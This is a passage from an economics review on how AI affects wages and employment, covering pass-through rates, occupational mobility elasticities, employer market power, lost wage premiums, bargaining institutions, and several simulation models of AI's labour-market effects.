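The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so higher rates could also explain the decline. Controlling for occupations' sensitivity to rates hardly changes the estimate, but this is a weak test because the sensitivity measure comes from earlier rate changes that mainly affected industries producing goods. It may not capture how higher rates affected software companies or banks. The decline continued after rates stabilized and then fell, which is better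 evidence that rates were not the cause.

Accounting for remote work also makes little difference in these data. Lambert and Schindler, whose measure of remote work the table uses, found that doing so considerably weakens the link between AI exposure and employment in data from online profiles and job postings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with the payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in the junior share of hiring, so the different results seem to come from the data.

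Of the three controls, education matters most: controlling for the share of graduates halves the estimate, and with all three controls it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But exposure and education are hard to separate, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed ones, so a problem specific to graduates can't explain the whole pattern.

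The wage estimates have fewer visible problems of this kind, since pay in exposed and unexposed occupations didn't diverge before 2022. The comparison within firms also removes the effect of interest rates on the firm as a whole, but not changes that affected exposed jobs more than other jobs in the same firm, such as a correction after overhiring analysts during the pandemic. Even in the stricter comparison within occupations, an apparent effect of AI could come from another change that affected particular specialties.

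### What each pattern would imply about pass-through

If AI lowered demand for exposed work, the American results imply opposite pass-through rates. The next table applies the formula from the first section, with the demand elasticity σ set to 1.34. The rows with no wage change or no employment change take the studies' results literally. The other rows show how much the implied rate depends on small changes that the studies might have missed.

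| Relative wage change | Relative employment change | Pass-through | Supply elasticity (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.9% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| −4.9% | −5% | 57% | 1.0 |
| −4.9% | −15.3% | 30% | 3.12 |
| −1% | −19% | 7% | 19 |
| 0 | −19% | 0% | Infinite |

Taken literally, the results imply either that nobody changes occupation or that everyone moves freely. Neither fits earlier estimates of the elasticity for the United States and Germany, most of which lie between about 0.4 and 5. Young people are probably more mobile than the average worker, because they haven't yet settled into an occupation, but an elasticity of 19 or more is hard to believe.

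Slow-moving wages more plausibly explain the second pattern. The formula assumes that pay adjusts until everyone who wants to work in the occupation at the going wage has a job there. If employers keep starting salaries fixed and hire fewer people, some applicants who would accept the salary don't get an offer. The fall in employment then reflects how many people employers want to hire, and the ratio of the wage and employment changes doesn't measure how easily workers can move.

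With pay fixed, a 19% fall in employment corresponds to a demand shock of about 14% (19/1.34). If pay later became flexible and θ were 3.12, the relative wage would fall by about 4.3% and employment would recover to about 13% below its starting point. A substantial wage loss could therefore follow the first years of flat pay.

That calculation probably overstates the loss, because σ measures substitution between occupations. An employer who wants fewer 23-year-old programmers can hire 35-year-olds instead, so demand for one age group is more elastic. If σ were 5 for young workers, a shock of only 3.8% would reduce their employment by 19%, and the eventual wage loss would be about 2.3%. A loss that small could be hard to see in the payroll data even if wages were fully flexible.

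Young people seem to have missed out on jobs as well as changing occupation. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the jobs they lost, but their total employment still fell by about 2%, while employment in every older age group grew, by as much as 11%. Some young people may have found work at firms outside the sample.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention that wages move slowly, and also suggest that AI may have removed expert tasks from some jobs and simpler tasks from others. As with accounting and inventory clerks, pay could then rise in some exposed occupations and fall in others, leaving the average flat.

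Fixed wages can't explain the first pattern, since pay changed. Workers may not be able to escape a pay cut easily because similar occupations are also exposed. Fan's elasticity for moves between groups of occupations is only 1.10. At that value, a 4.9% wage loss would reduce employment by about 5%, which is easier to miss than the 15% implied by an elasticity of 3.12. People also need time to retrain and move, so the elasticity should be lower over three years than over two decades.

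Workers' moves between employers fit this explanation. In the Revelio data, going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure lowers the share of workers who move directly to another job each year by 2.8 percentage points, or 29% of the earlier average. Moves into lasting non-employment didn't change. Exposed workers seem to be staying in their jobs because they have fewer good alternatives, and Azar and colleagues infer that their employers have gained power to hold down pay. Many of these moves are within the same occupation, however, so they don't measure θ.

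Employment could also hold steady while pay falls if AI allows more people to do an occupation's work, since newcomers may replace those who leave. With θ at 3.12, newcomers would have to equal about 15% of the workforce to offset the departures that a 4.9% pay cut would cause, which seems too many for three years. With θ at 1.10, they would have to equal only about 5%. Easier entry would then make pass-through look higher than it is, as it could in Fan's estimates for automation.

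## Evidence on how employers set pay

The pass-through rates given so far assume a competitive labor market. In such a market, an employer that underpays loses its workers to rivals, nobody earns more than they could elsewhere, and wages fall as soon as demand for labor does. None of this holds exactly, so wages can fall by more or less than the formula predicts.

### How quits measure market power

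An employer has market power if it can cut pay without losing all its workers. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, measure this power by the firm-level supply elasticity (ε), the percentage of its workers that a firm would lose if it alone cut pay by 1%. In a perfectly competitive market, ε is infinite. Most of the estimates they review lie between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. NBER's *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* gives a similar figure, with perhaps 20 to 30% of workers leaving after a 10% pay cut, even in large cities in rich countries.

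This elasticity differs from θ, which measures moves between occupations. A bookkeeper who leaves one bank for another counts toward ε but not θ.

If a firm maximizes profit and faces no other constraint on pay, then

wage = ε/(1 + ε) × the revenue an extra worker brings in.

With ε at 4, a worker who brings in $40 an hour earns $32. If that revenue falls by 5% to $38 and ε doesn't change, pay also falls by 5%, to $30.40. Constant market power therefore doesn't affect pass-through. But if the technology also leaves workers with fewer employers to move to, and ε falls to 3, pay drops by 11% to $28.50, more than twice the percentage fall in revenue. The competitive formula can't produce this result, because its pass-through rate never exceeds 100%.

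Researchers often infer ε from how many fewer people leave when a firm pays more. They commonly approximate it by doubling this response, assuming that higher pay attracts new workers as strongly as it keeps existing ones.

### Quits and job changes after ChatGPT

Azar and colleagues applied this method to about 34 million observations of American workers. A simple comparison of pay and quits could mislead, because firms may raise pay when they expect people to leave. Azar and colleagues therefore used only the part of a firm's pay that reflects how generously it pays workers in other occupations.

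After 2022, workers became less responsive to pay at every level of AI exposure, and the change was largest at the highest exposure. The table shows results for three of the five exposure groups, each at its average exposure. The last column, calculated from the one before it, shows how far wages would fall if workers' productivity stayed the same.

| Exposure to AI | Fall in the leaving rate for 1% higher pay, before and after ChatGPT | Implied pay as a share of what the worker brings in | Implied wage change |
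|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.9%, then 1.4% | 79%, then 73% | −7.4% |
| Middle fifth | 2.3%, then 1.4% | 82%, then 74% | −9.6% |
| Highest fifth | 5.2%, then 2.9% | 91%, then 85% | −6.2% |

Azar and colleagues emphasize that the gap between pay and productivity, as a percentage of pay, grew by 75% in the most exposed group and by 38% in the least exposed. But the gap in the most exposed group started small, so its implied wage loss is the smallest of the three groups. Taken literally, these figures can't explain why pay in exposed occupations fell relative to pay elsewhere. They fit a general cooling of the job market after 2022 at least as well, since earlier research found that workers respond less to pay when jobs are scarce. Azar and colleagues treat the pay shares as illustrations, because employers also consider morale, fairness and benefits when they set wages.

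The 2.8-point fall in moves to a new job, reported in the previous section, is more direct evidence. Over the same range of exposure, the share of workers leaving their employer each year fell by 3.0 points, or 19% of its earlier average, and the fall in moves to a new job accounts for almost all of that decline.

Fewer people left their jobs in every combination of age and rank, but starting pay showed no clear decline in senior positions, so lower mobility doesn't always come with lower pay. Azar and colleagues infer that employers have gained power over pay, but they don't claim this was independent of demand. The same pattern could arise because firms want less of the exposed work, have become choosier about hiring, or employ people who can't easily move into less exposed jobs. The estimates don't separate these causes.

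### Jobs that pay a premium

Some jobs pay more than their workers could earn elsewhere, and economists call the excess a rent. Employers may pay it to motivate workers, or because of a union agreement, a licensing rule or custom. Higher pay for scarce skills or unpleasant work doesn't count as a rent.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that firms have the most reason to automate jobs that pay more than the same workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose two jobs suit the same workers, but one pays $20 an hour and the other $27. A machine can do an hour of either job for $24, so employers automate only the $27 job, and its workers move to jobs that pay $20. For each hour automated, the employer saves $3 and the worker loses $7. The economy loses $4, because it spends $24 on a machine to free an hour of labor worth $20 elsewhere.

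This adds a term to the wage equation of the task model:

dln w = (1/λ) × (dln y − d) − r × d.

As before, y is output, λ measures substitution between tasks, and d is the share of a group's tasks that machines take over. The new term r is the extra premium in the automated jobs, relative to the group's average job. If r is 0.35 and d is 10%, the group's average wage falls by a further 3.5%. Displaced workers compete for other workers' tasks, so those workers share the loss caused by lower demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the exposed group bears only about 40% of that loss, but it bears the whole loss of the premium.

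They looked for lost premiums among the 500 demographic groups from their earlier study in two ways. The first used differences in pay within each group. The lowest-paid members probably earn no premium, so their losses should reflect only lower demand. For every 10 percentage points of tasks lost, wages fell by about 16% between the 5th and 40th percentiles of a group's pay, but by 25 to 30% between the 70th and 90th. At the 99th percentile, wages again fell by about 16%, which fits the theory if some of the best-paid jobs can't be automated.

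Losing 10 percentage points of its tasks to automation lowered a group's average wage by about 19%, after controlling for education, sex and changes between industries. Lost wage premiums accounted for 3.7 percentage points of this decline, or about one-fifth. Adjusting for working conditions reduced their contribution to 2.8 points.

The second method gives each type of job a fixed premium and calculates how far exposed groups moved into jobs with lower premiums. Acemoglu and Restrepo tried four measures.

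| Measure of a job's premium | Estimated extra premium in automated jobs (r) |
|---|---|
| Pay relative to other industries and occupations in 1980 | 39% |
| Pay lost by workers who were laid off and found new jobs | 20% |
| How rarely workers leave for another employer | 28% |
| How rarely workers quit into unemployment | 45% |

Their central estimate is 35%. The second method helps to rule out weaker unions as the explanation. If unions had lost the power to win higher pay in existing jobs, this could appear as an effect of automation under the first method, but not under the second, which holds each job's premium fixed. Neither method fully separates a premium from the value of experience that is useful only in the old job. A machinist with 20 years' practice on one type of machine would rarely quit, and would lose pay after a layoff, even if the job paid no premium.

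In the full model, automation explains 52% of the change in wage differences between groups, including 10 percentage points through lost premiums. It raises the average real wage by 0.5%, compared with 4.5% if premiums are ignored. These estimates assume that every kind of automation cuts costs by 30%, a figure taken from research on industrial robots.

Premiums also affect the mobility gain, because Fan's formula assumes that workers who leave were nearly indifferent between their old and new jobs. A worker displaced from a job that paid 35% more than their next best option loses 26% of their pay by moving.

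### Bargaining and wage floors

When pay can't fall, one would expect employers to cut jobs or hiring instead. The Dutch workers discussed earlier fit this pattern, since automation reduced the days they worked but barely changed their wage rates. The results are more complicated in research that compares bargaining arrangements.

Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, studied German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. Some had a works council, an elected employee body that can veto dismissals unless a labor court overrules it. Works councils have no mandate to bargain over wages, but they can influence which pay grade a worker is placed in. The researchers matched workers at adopting plants with similar workers elsewhere, separately for plants with and without a council, and compared the effects of robot adoption in the two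 groups. The data cover about 18,000 employees, according to *Technologisation*, a summary by ZEW, the institute where one of the researchers works.

Robots raised the share of production workers who stayed with their employer by about 4 percentage points in plants with works councils, but not in plants without them. Councils also prevented pay cuts, which kept wages about 3.5% higher for older workers and those doing routine manual work. The workers best protected against pay cuts were therefore no more likely to lose their jobs. However, when replacements were hard to find, plants without councils kept as many workers as plants with them.

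Councils aren't assigned at random. The plants that had them also bought better robots, trained more workers and had faster productivity growth, so some of the protection may have come from these differences. The study also follows only people who already had jobs. Robots in Germany reduced manufacturing employment mainly through less hiring of young people, so newcomers may have been harmed. Haapanala, Marx and Parolin (2021) similarly conclude that unions widen the gap between protected and unprotected workers when technology changes industrial jobs, although the wider gap doesn't translate fully into unemployment.

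Bargaining may also affect how much firms automate. *Automation and collective agreements* finds that Dutch firms with their own collective agreement spend more on automation than firms without one, and tend to have slower employment growth. This fits the idea that employers automate expensive jobs first, but firms that negotiate their own agreements may differ in other ways. If agreements do encourage automation, they change the size of the demand shock as well as how it is split between pay and jobs.

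When a minimum wage prevents an employer from cutting pay, the employer doesn't necessarily cut jobs instead. Suppose a worker brings in $20 an hour and the minimum wage of $15 is more than the employer would otherwise pay. If demand falls by 10%, the worker still brings in $18, so the employer has no reason to cut the job, and the whole loss comes out of profit. If the worker had brought in only $16 to begin with, the same fall in demand would reduce that to $14.40, making the job unprofitable.

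Robots can also weaken workers' bargaining position before anyone installs them, because employers can threaten to automate. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, tested this with data on German districts from 1998 to 2018. Manufacturing workers received an average of 79 cents for each extra euro they brought in. Greater exposure to robots had no detectable effect on this share overall. The share appeared to fall with exposure for routine workers in East German districts with low union coverage, but the evidence is fragile. A similar result for all East German routine workers is no longer statistically significant after a correction for districts with similar industries.

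The most relevant comparison for AI is the Danish one described earlier, in which chatbot users with flexible pay fared no differently from those with centrally set pay. That is weak evidence about pay rigidity, because demand showed no sign of falling for either group.

### How the competitive formula goes wrong

The next table uses the earlier example of a 10% demand shock, with σ at 1.34 and θ at 3.12. Each of the last three rows changes one assumption. In the second row, employers with growing market power reduce pay by 2% relative to what workers bring in. In the third, the jobs that disappear paid a 35% premium, and people choose occupations based on pay excluding that premium. In the fourth, pay can fall by only 1% for now. The last column shows what a researcher who assumed competitive pay would calculate from the wage and employment changes.

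| Case | Wage | Employment | Calculated pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive pay | −3.0% | −9.4% | 30% |
| Growing market power | −3.6% | −11.2% | 30% |
| Lost premiums | −6.3% | −9.4% | 47% |
| Rigid pay | −1.0% | −12.1% | 10% |

When employers' market power grows, the researcher would still calculate a pass-through rate of 30%, but would infer a 12% demand shock instead of the actual 10%. The wage has fallen by 36% of the actual shock, so the calculated rate understates the technology's effect on pay. If nobody could leave the occupation, the wage would fall by 12%, more than demand did.

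When workers lose premiums, the calculated rate overstates how far pay falls in any given job. The researcher would also conclude that workers are half as mobile as they really are, with θ at 1.5. The size of this error depends on the wage data. Fan's estimates cover people only while they stay in an occupation, so they leave out premiums that workers lose by changing occupation.

When pay is rigid, the estimated rate is too low and workers appear far more mobile than they are, with θ at about 12. The error shrinks as wages adjust, so it matters more for the three years of data since ChatGPT than for Fan's two decades of data.

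The evidence on worker mobility is still a better basis for calculating pass-through. Fan's average supply elasticity and that of Böhm and colleagues both fall between 2 and 3.2, although the two studies used different data and methods in different countries. Research on market power is just as extensive, but most of it measures the level of that power, while pass-through depends on how technology changes it. For AI, the evidence on that change comes mainly from Azar and colleagues, whose figures don't match the pattern of relative wages. The estimates of lost premiums are more consistent, but they come from a single paper about demographic groups, so they can't yet be used to correct the pass-through rate for a particular occupation. The works council results show that institutions can protect existing workers, but not how quickly pay adjusts across an occupation.

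## Simulations of AI's effect on wages

Less than four years of data can't show where pay will settle once AI has spread and workers have had time to change jobs, so economists also simulate the outcome. Fan's pass-through rates for AI and the German projections start from an assumed change in demand or wages for each occupation. Four other models start from what AI can do in each occupation and derive the changes in pay from that. All four calculate what would happen to pay if AI had certain capabilities, but don't estimate how likely AI is to have them.

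### When the mix of tasks changes

Automation often changes the mix of tasks in an occupation without eliminating the occupation, which economists call job transformation. After power looms arrived, for example, weavers spent more of their time fixing mechanical problems and coordinating work across several looms. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models this process. In the model, each occupation is a bundle of tasks, and its workers must do every task that machines don't. Each worker has a separate, fixed skill level for each task.

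Suppose a clerk's job is half processing records and half dealing with customers, and a clerk of ordinary skill at both earns $20 an hour. Ana is 44% better than an ordinary clerk at records and ordinary with customers, while Ben is ordinary at records and 44% better with customers. In the model, productivity is the geometric mean of a worker's skills, weighted by each task's importance, so both earn $24 (20 × √(1.44 × 1)). AI then takes over the records, and clerks spend all their time with customers. If an ordinary clerk still earns $20, Ana's pay falls to $20 and Ben's rises to $28.80, although they had the same job, pay and exposure score.

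The general formula, with skills and wages in logs, is

wage change = occupation-wide change + e × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task),

where e is the share of working time that the automated task used to take. The occupation-wide change combines the displacement and productivity effects. It is zero in the example, so only the second part matters.

Ana may now leave for another job involving records. If it pays her $22 an hour, she loses $2 an hour instead of $4. Clerical work also now attracts people who used to avoid it. Cara is as good with customers as Ben but 36% worse than an ordinary clerk at records. She took a different job at $22 because clerical work would have paid her $19.20, but it would now pay her $28.80. If Cara replaces Ana, the average clerk's wage rises by 20%, while the two original clerks gain only about 6% on average and Ana loses pay.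 The difference is again composition bias, caused here by automation changing who works as a clerk.

### Estimating skills at each task

The model requires people's skills at each task as an input, but no dataset records them. Freund and Mann first used language models to help sort about 19,000 O*NET task descriptions into 38 kinds of task, and to estimate how workers in 93 occupations divide their time between them. A single kind of task takes up more than half of workers' time in only two of these occupations. Freund and Mann then inferred skills from the jobs and wages of 6,033 Americans in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed the same people since 1979.

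The paper illustrates the method with software engineers, who write code, and economists, who write both code and text. If someone has had both jobs, her pay as an engineer shows how well she codes, and her pay as an economist then shows how well she writes. If she has only been an economist, her choice suggests that she doesn't code well enough to prefer engineering. The estimation finds the averages, spreads and correlations of skills that make the observed wages and choices most likely.

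When Freund and Mann simulated workers with known skills, their method recovered those skills, but this only shows that the method works if the model is right. The time estimates are easier to check against real data, and they correlate strongly with a German survey in which workers reported how they spent their time. Simulated workers also tend to move between occupations with similar tasks, as real workers do.

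The simulated workers change occupation far too often, however. Only 18% stay in the same one from one year to the next, compared with 63% in the survey, because switching costs nothing in the model. Freund and Mann acknowledge that this may overstate the wage gains of people who enter exposed occupations.

### Who gains and who loses when AI processes records

In the 2025 simulation, AI completely takes over processing and analyzing records. Average pay rises most in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks, but the people who worked in them beforehand lose on average. Workers who specialized in records leave and take large pay cuts. Those who stay are better at dealing with customers or coordinating work, and their pay rises. Lawyers who stay, for example, tend to be good at communication and negotiation. The largest gains go to people who newly enter these occupations.

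Freund and Mann also estimate that people differ more in their skill at the tasks most exposed to language models than at the manual tasks most exposed to robots. The more people's skill at a task differs, the more automating it changes who suits the occupation. Average wages by occupation are therefore a worse guide to what happens to individuals under AI than they were under robots.

That simulation holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, equivalent to setting the demand elasticity σ to infinity. Workers who enter an occupation then don't lower anyone's pay, so there are no ripple effects. Freund and Mann (2026), in a newer version of *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, let prices adjust and set σ to 2. They also automate part of every kind of task, using the share of its detailed tasks that Eloundou and co-authors rated as fully automatable.

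In this version, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain on average because they can concentrate on what they do best, while those in highly exposed occupations lose on average because machines take over the work they are best at. The biggest gains and the biggest losses both occur among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Many of those who lose would not do better by switching, because AI also lowers what they could earn in their next-best occupations. Fan's model has the same clustering problem, since AI exposure is concentrated in cognitive work, but in Fan's model the problem also depends on each person's own skills.

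Low earners gain slightly more than high earners. AI lowers the return to analytical skills, which are more common among high earners, and raises the return to social skills. The differences are small, and average wage changes range from about −1% to +3% across the wage distribution. One reason is that the machines are only just productive enough to be worth using, like the "so-so" technologies described earlier. Another is that the ratings of what AI can automate date from 2023, so they probably understate what current systems can do.

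To check the model against past data, the newer version compares the task mix of occupations before and after 2000. The model reproduces the rising return to social skills and the decline of middle-wage jobs that other researchers have documented. This supports the model, but the test isn't fully independent because the skill estimates use wages and job choices from both periods.

The results also depend on employers keeping each bundle of tasks together. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) cites research by Garicano, Li and Wu, which found that AI can remove a task from a loosely connected bundle, leaving a narrower job, while closely connected tasks stay together. If some records still needed a person, an employer with a loose bundle could give all those records to Ana and the customers to Ben. Ana would then lose less than the model predicts.

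### When AI makes tasks easier

In Freund and Mann's model, AI changes which tasks people do but not how hard those tasks are. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) adds simplification, in which AI reduces the skill a task requires. In their model, AI can also automate a task completely or augment it by helping everyone do it faster.

They asked language models to rate all three effects for about 19,500 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the moderate scenario, AI automates 22% of tasks and saves 25% of workers' time on average. The most common simplification lowers a skill requirement by one point on a seven-point scale.

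Unlike Freund and Mann, they measure people's skills directly, using aptitude tests that participants in the same American survey took when they were young. The tests cover manual, math, technical and verbal skills, and questions about matters such as sociability and self-esteem provide a measure of social skill. From wages and job histories, Althoff and Reichardt estimate how much less productive people are at tasks for which they are underqualified. For a shortfall in one skill,

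relative productivity = exp(−0.044 × shortfall²).

The shortfall is squared, so simplification helps the least qualified most, as the table shows.

| Points below the requirement | Productivity relative to a worker who meets it | Gain if AI lowers the requirement by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 96% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 84% | 14% |
| 3 | 67% | 25% |

Simplification narrows pay differences both within and between occupations. Less skilled workers catch up with their colleagues, and more people become able to do well-paid work and enter those occupations, which lowers relative pay there. In the simulation, relative wages often fall the most in the occupations that gain the most employment. The pass-through formula doesn't apply to these occupations because, as with inventory clerks, the supply of capable workers has changed.

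Automation and augmentation have little effect on inequality in this model. Within an occupation, they mostly raise everyone's productivity by a similar percentage. Between occupations, price changes offset much of the difference in productivity gains. Althoff and Reichardt set σ at 1.57, so if productivity in one occupation rises by 10% and no workers change occupations, the price of its output falls by about 6% and its relative wage rises by only about 4%.

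In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28%. Augmentation adds about 22 percentage points and automation 8, while simplification subtracts about 3 because workers learn less from easier tasks. The 90–10 ratio, the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th, falls by 24%, compared with 13% under slow progress and 33% under rapid progress. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly.

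Some of the evidence for simplification comes from experiments in which AI helped less skilled workers more than skilled ones, and some comes from job advertisements. Althoff and Reichardt measured the expertise that employers ask for by how often advertisements use specialized words. Since 2022, this measure has fallen faster in occupations where they predict more simplification. By early 2026, one extra standard deviation of predicted simplification went with a relative fall of 0.4 standard deviations in the measure.

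Neither kind of evidence shows that people outside an occupation can now do its work. The best-known experiments compare people who already do similar jobs, but the model also predicts that people will enter occupations that were previously too difficult for them. If AI already made expert work much easier to enter, employers would probably hire more beginners. American payroll records show the opposite for young people in exposed occupations, although employers may take years to redesign entry-level jobs.

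Almost all of the average wage gain also depends on AI becoming easier to adopt. The main results assume that everyone uses AI, but less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it. When Althoff and Reichardt add adoption costs, estimated from current use, average wages rise by only 0.3%. The 90–10 ratio still falls by 15%, which is most of the reduction in inequality in the main results.

### Mobility by age and type of work

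Carpena and Galle model AI more simply and focus on how easily workers can change occupation. They estimate one reallocation elasticity for moves within the routine and nonroutine groups of occupations and another for moves between the two groups. They estimate both separately for young, middle-aged and older workers, using changes in which occupations different demographic groups specialized in. Workers move more readily within a group than between groups, so displaced clerks compete mainly with other routine workers. Workers also move less readily as they age, so older clerks are more likely to remain clerks and accept lower relative pay.

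Carpena and Galle can estimate mobility from past data, but they have to assume how AI changes demand. They represent AI as an improvement in machines, scaled by exposure scores. They take σ and η (how readily machines replace workers within an occupation) from outside evidence and allow η to differ between occupations. Where possible, they draw on early studies that found falling employment in exposed occupations, particularly where people use AI to automate tasks, so those studies can't independently confirm the simulation.

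In the simulation, real wages rise in every occupation because AI makes a wide range of work cheaper. Administrative workers and scientific technicians gain least because their jobs are highly exposed and have an η well above σ. Employment changes more than relative wages do, and AI also has substantial indirect effects on less exposed occupations.

In an extended model with unemployment and variable working hours, average real income rises by 8.7%. About 20% of this gain comes from longer hours and 30% from a higher employment rate. The rest, a little over 4% of income, comes from higher pay per hour. The 8.7% is therefore not comparable with Althoff and Reichardt's 28%, which is a change in wages alone.

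Lower-income groups gain more on average, and high-school dropouts gain the most. But the correlation between a group's initial income and its income growth is only −0.27, so initial income accounts for about 7% of the variation in gains. Many low-income groups gain less than better-paid ones.

### The next-best occupation

*AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes* (Koca, 2025) examines what exposed workers could earn in their next-best occupation and what happens to the people already working there. It uses German employment records for 1998 to 2021, from the same kind of 2% sample that Böhm and colleagues used. Because nobody has worked in every occupation, Koca groups workers with similar strengths into a limited number of types. He then uses the wages of everyone in a type to estimate how well its members would do in occupations they haven't tried.

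Suppose a translator earns $30 an hour and AI lowers translators' pay by 10%, to $27. A specialist who could earn only $20 elsewhere stays and loses the full 10%. A generalist who could earn $29 as an editor moves and loses about 3%. But if enough translators become editors, editors' pay may fall, say by 5%. The generalist then earns $27.55, a loss of about 8%, and existing editors lose 5% even though AI can't do any of their work. In Koca's simulation, generalists still fare better than specialists.

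The model assumes an extreme form of AI that does the automated tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, so an occupation's output depends only on the tasks that people still do. If AI takes over 20% of the tasks, workers can spend 25% more time on the rest (1/0.8 = 1.25) and produce 25% more. The extra output lowers its price, and the relative wage can rise or fall. Suppose nobody changes occupation. If σ is 1.34, the price falls by about 15% and the relative wage rises by about 6%. If σ is 0.5, the price falls by 36% and the relative wage falls by 20%.

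Specialization means different things in Koca's model and in Freund and Mann's. Koca measures how well people suit whole occupations, and AI changes pay by the same percentage for everyone who stays in a given occupation. Specialists fare worse because they lose more by leaving. Freund and Mann measure skills at separate tasks, so specialists can gain if AI automates the tasks they are less good at.

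Koca's results may understate how hard it is for workers to adjust. The estimated model includes the cost of switching occupations, but Koca simulates the labor market after AI by moving workers to the occupations that pay them most. Some of those moves might take years or never happen.

### Why the projections differ

The table compares the main assumptions and results, using the newer version of Freund and Mann's model.

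| Model | Size of the AI shock | Worker mobility | Real pay | Relative pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freund and Mann | Part of each task automated, with almost no cost saving | Limited only by skills and preferences | Small average gain | Low earners gain slightly more |
| Althoff and Reichardt | 22% of tasks automated, 25% of time saved, easier tasks | Switching costs equivalent to a 29% pay cut | Wages +28%, or +0.3% with adoption costs | 90–10 ratio −24%, or −15% with adoption costs |
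| Carpena and Galle | Better machines, scaled by exposure | Lower for older workers and between groups | Wages rise in all occupations; income +8.7% | Administrative workers fall behind |
| Koca | Free, unlimited AI in automated tasks | Depends on pay in the next-best occupation | More output per worker, but lower prices for exposed work | Generalists do better than specialists |

The differences in average pay mostly reflect what each model assumes about AI's productivity. In Freund and Mann's model, machines save very little money, while in Althoff and Reichardt's, AI cuts the cost of automated tasks by 27% and also speeds up much of the remaining work. Althoff and Reichardt's 28% gain is close to the 23 points of extra growth by 2050 that economists in one survey expected from moderate AI progress. But the AI experts in that survey expected 86 points, so the economists' forecast is only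 weak support for the 28% figure.

The models also differ in how machines replace workers. Carpena and Galle use a single number, η, for each occupation, so they can't distinguish Ana from Ben. In the other three models, machines completely replace people in the automated tasks, and the effect on pay depends on the tasks that remain. Althoff and Reichardt set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.49, so doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. Freund and Mann set it at 1.

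Higher mobility generally reduces differences in relative pay, but it rarely determines whether high or low earners gain more. That depends mainly on which skills AI makes less valuable. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, inequality narrows because simplifying tasks reduces the advantage of being skilled. In Freund and Mann's model, it narrows slightly because people spend less of their time on analytical tasks. When Freund and Mann keep the task mix fixed, the extra gain for low earners disappears.

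Inequality can also widen. Koca describes a Danish simulation by Smeets, Tian and Traiberman in which low earners lose in absolute terms and middle earners gain most. Their model sets the elasticity of substitution between the outputs of different sectors at only 0.2, so a sector that becomes more productive has to cut its prices sharply to sell the extra output. Koca thinks this low elasticity probably explains the different result. But the two studies also use different exposure scores, and the Danish shock may reduce productivity in some sectors, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the elasticity.

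The simulations disagree most about social skills. Freund and Mann project a higher return to them, because people spend more time on customers and coordination once machines process the information. Althoff and Reichardt project a lower return, with college majors that rely on verbal and social skills, such as law and political science, losing value relative to engineering. In their model, AI can also help people who are bad at a social task do it better. Experiments that measure how much AI narrows the gap between good and bad negotiators or customer service agents would help show which projection is more accurate.

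## Models of adjustment over time and over a career

Most of the simulations above compare the labor market before AI with the labor market after everyone has adjusted. Pass-through is usually higher in the years between, because few people change occupation in any one year. Changing can mean retraining, searching for a job and giving up the value of past experience. Established workers have the most to lose, so much of the adjustment comes from young people who choose a different occupation when they start their careers.

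### Pass-through in the first years

In the earlier example, with σ at 1.34 and θ at 3.12, a shock would cut pay by 10% if nobody moved. Suppose a fixed share of the workforce chooses an occupation each year based on current pay, and everyone else stays put. That share is 2.5% if people work for 40 years and choose only once, but it might be 10% if many established workers also reconsider.

| Years since the shock | Pass-through if 2.5% choose each year | Pass-through if 10% choose each year |
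|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 94% | 77% |
| 5 | 75% | 39% |
| 10 | 59% | 31% |
| 20 | 42% | 30% |

Both columns approach 30%, the long-run rate from the formula. Pass-through also depends on the speed of the technology, because workers can respond to the early stages of a slow shock before the later ones arrive. If 10% of workers choose each year, pass-through is 36% at the end of a shock spread evenly over 35 years, but 67% at the end of an equally large shock that takes five years.

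The table assumes that pay adjusts at once, as Fan's model does. With rigid pay, measured pass-through would start low and rise instead.

### Fan's transition model

Fan estimates how quickly workers move and uses the estimate in a year-by-year version of his model. Each year in the model, workers draw new abilities for every occupation, consider current and expected future pay, and move if the gain exceeds the cost of switching. The US Current Population Survey is too small to measure moves among 306 occupations, so he sorts them into 15 groups with similar skills and calculates how many people moved between each pair of groups from 1976 to 2019.

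People also move because they expect better pay later, so comparing moves with current wages alone would be misleading. Fan uses the following year's moves to infer those expectations. After accounting for them, the elasticity of moves with respect to current pay is about 0.07, with estimates from 0.063 to 0.080 and standard errors of around 0.02.

As a rough illustration, suppose 200 of every 10,000 people in one group normally move to another each year. If pay in the second group is 10% higher for a single year, only about one more person moves. If the raise is permanent, up to about 35 more people move each year. Workers in Fan's model value each future year at 96% of the one before, so a permanent raise is worth up to 25 times as much to them as a one-year raise.

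The 0.07 measures yearly moves, so it isn't directly comparable with the elasticities of 1.10 and 3.12, which measure the eventual change in the workforce. The 0.07 also excludes moves within a group, which are the easiest to make.

Fan uses the model to calculate what would have happened without automation since 1985. Changes in employment absorbed about two-thirds of the shift in relative demand, and the other third became changes in relative pay. The one-third share is close to his static average of 35%, because automation spread slowly enough for workers to adjust as it happened.

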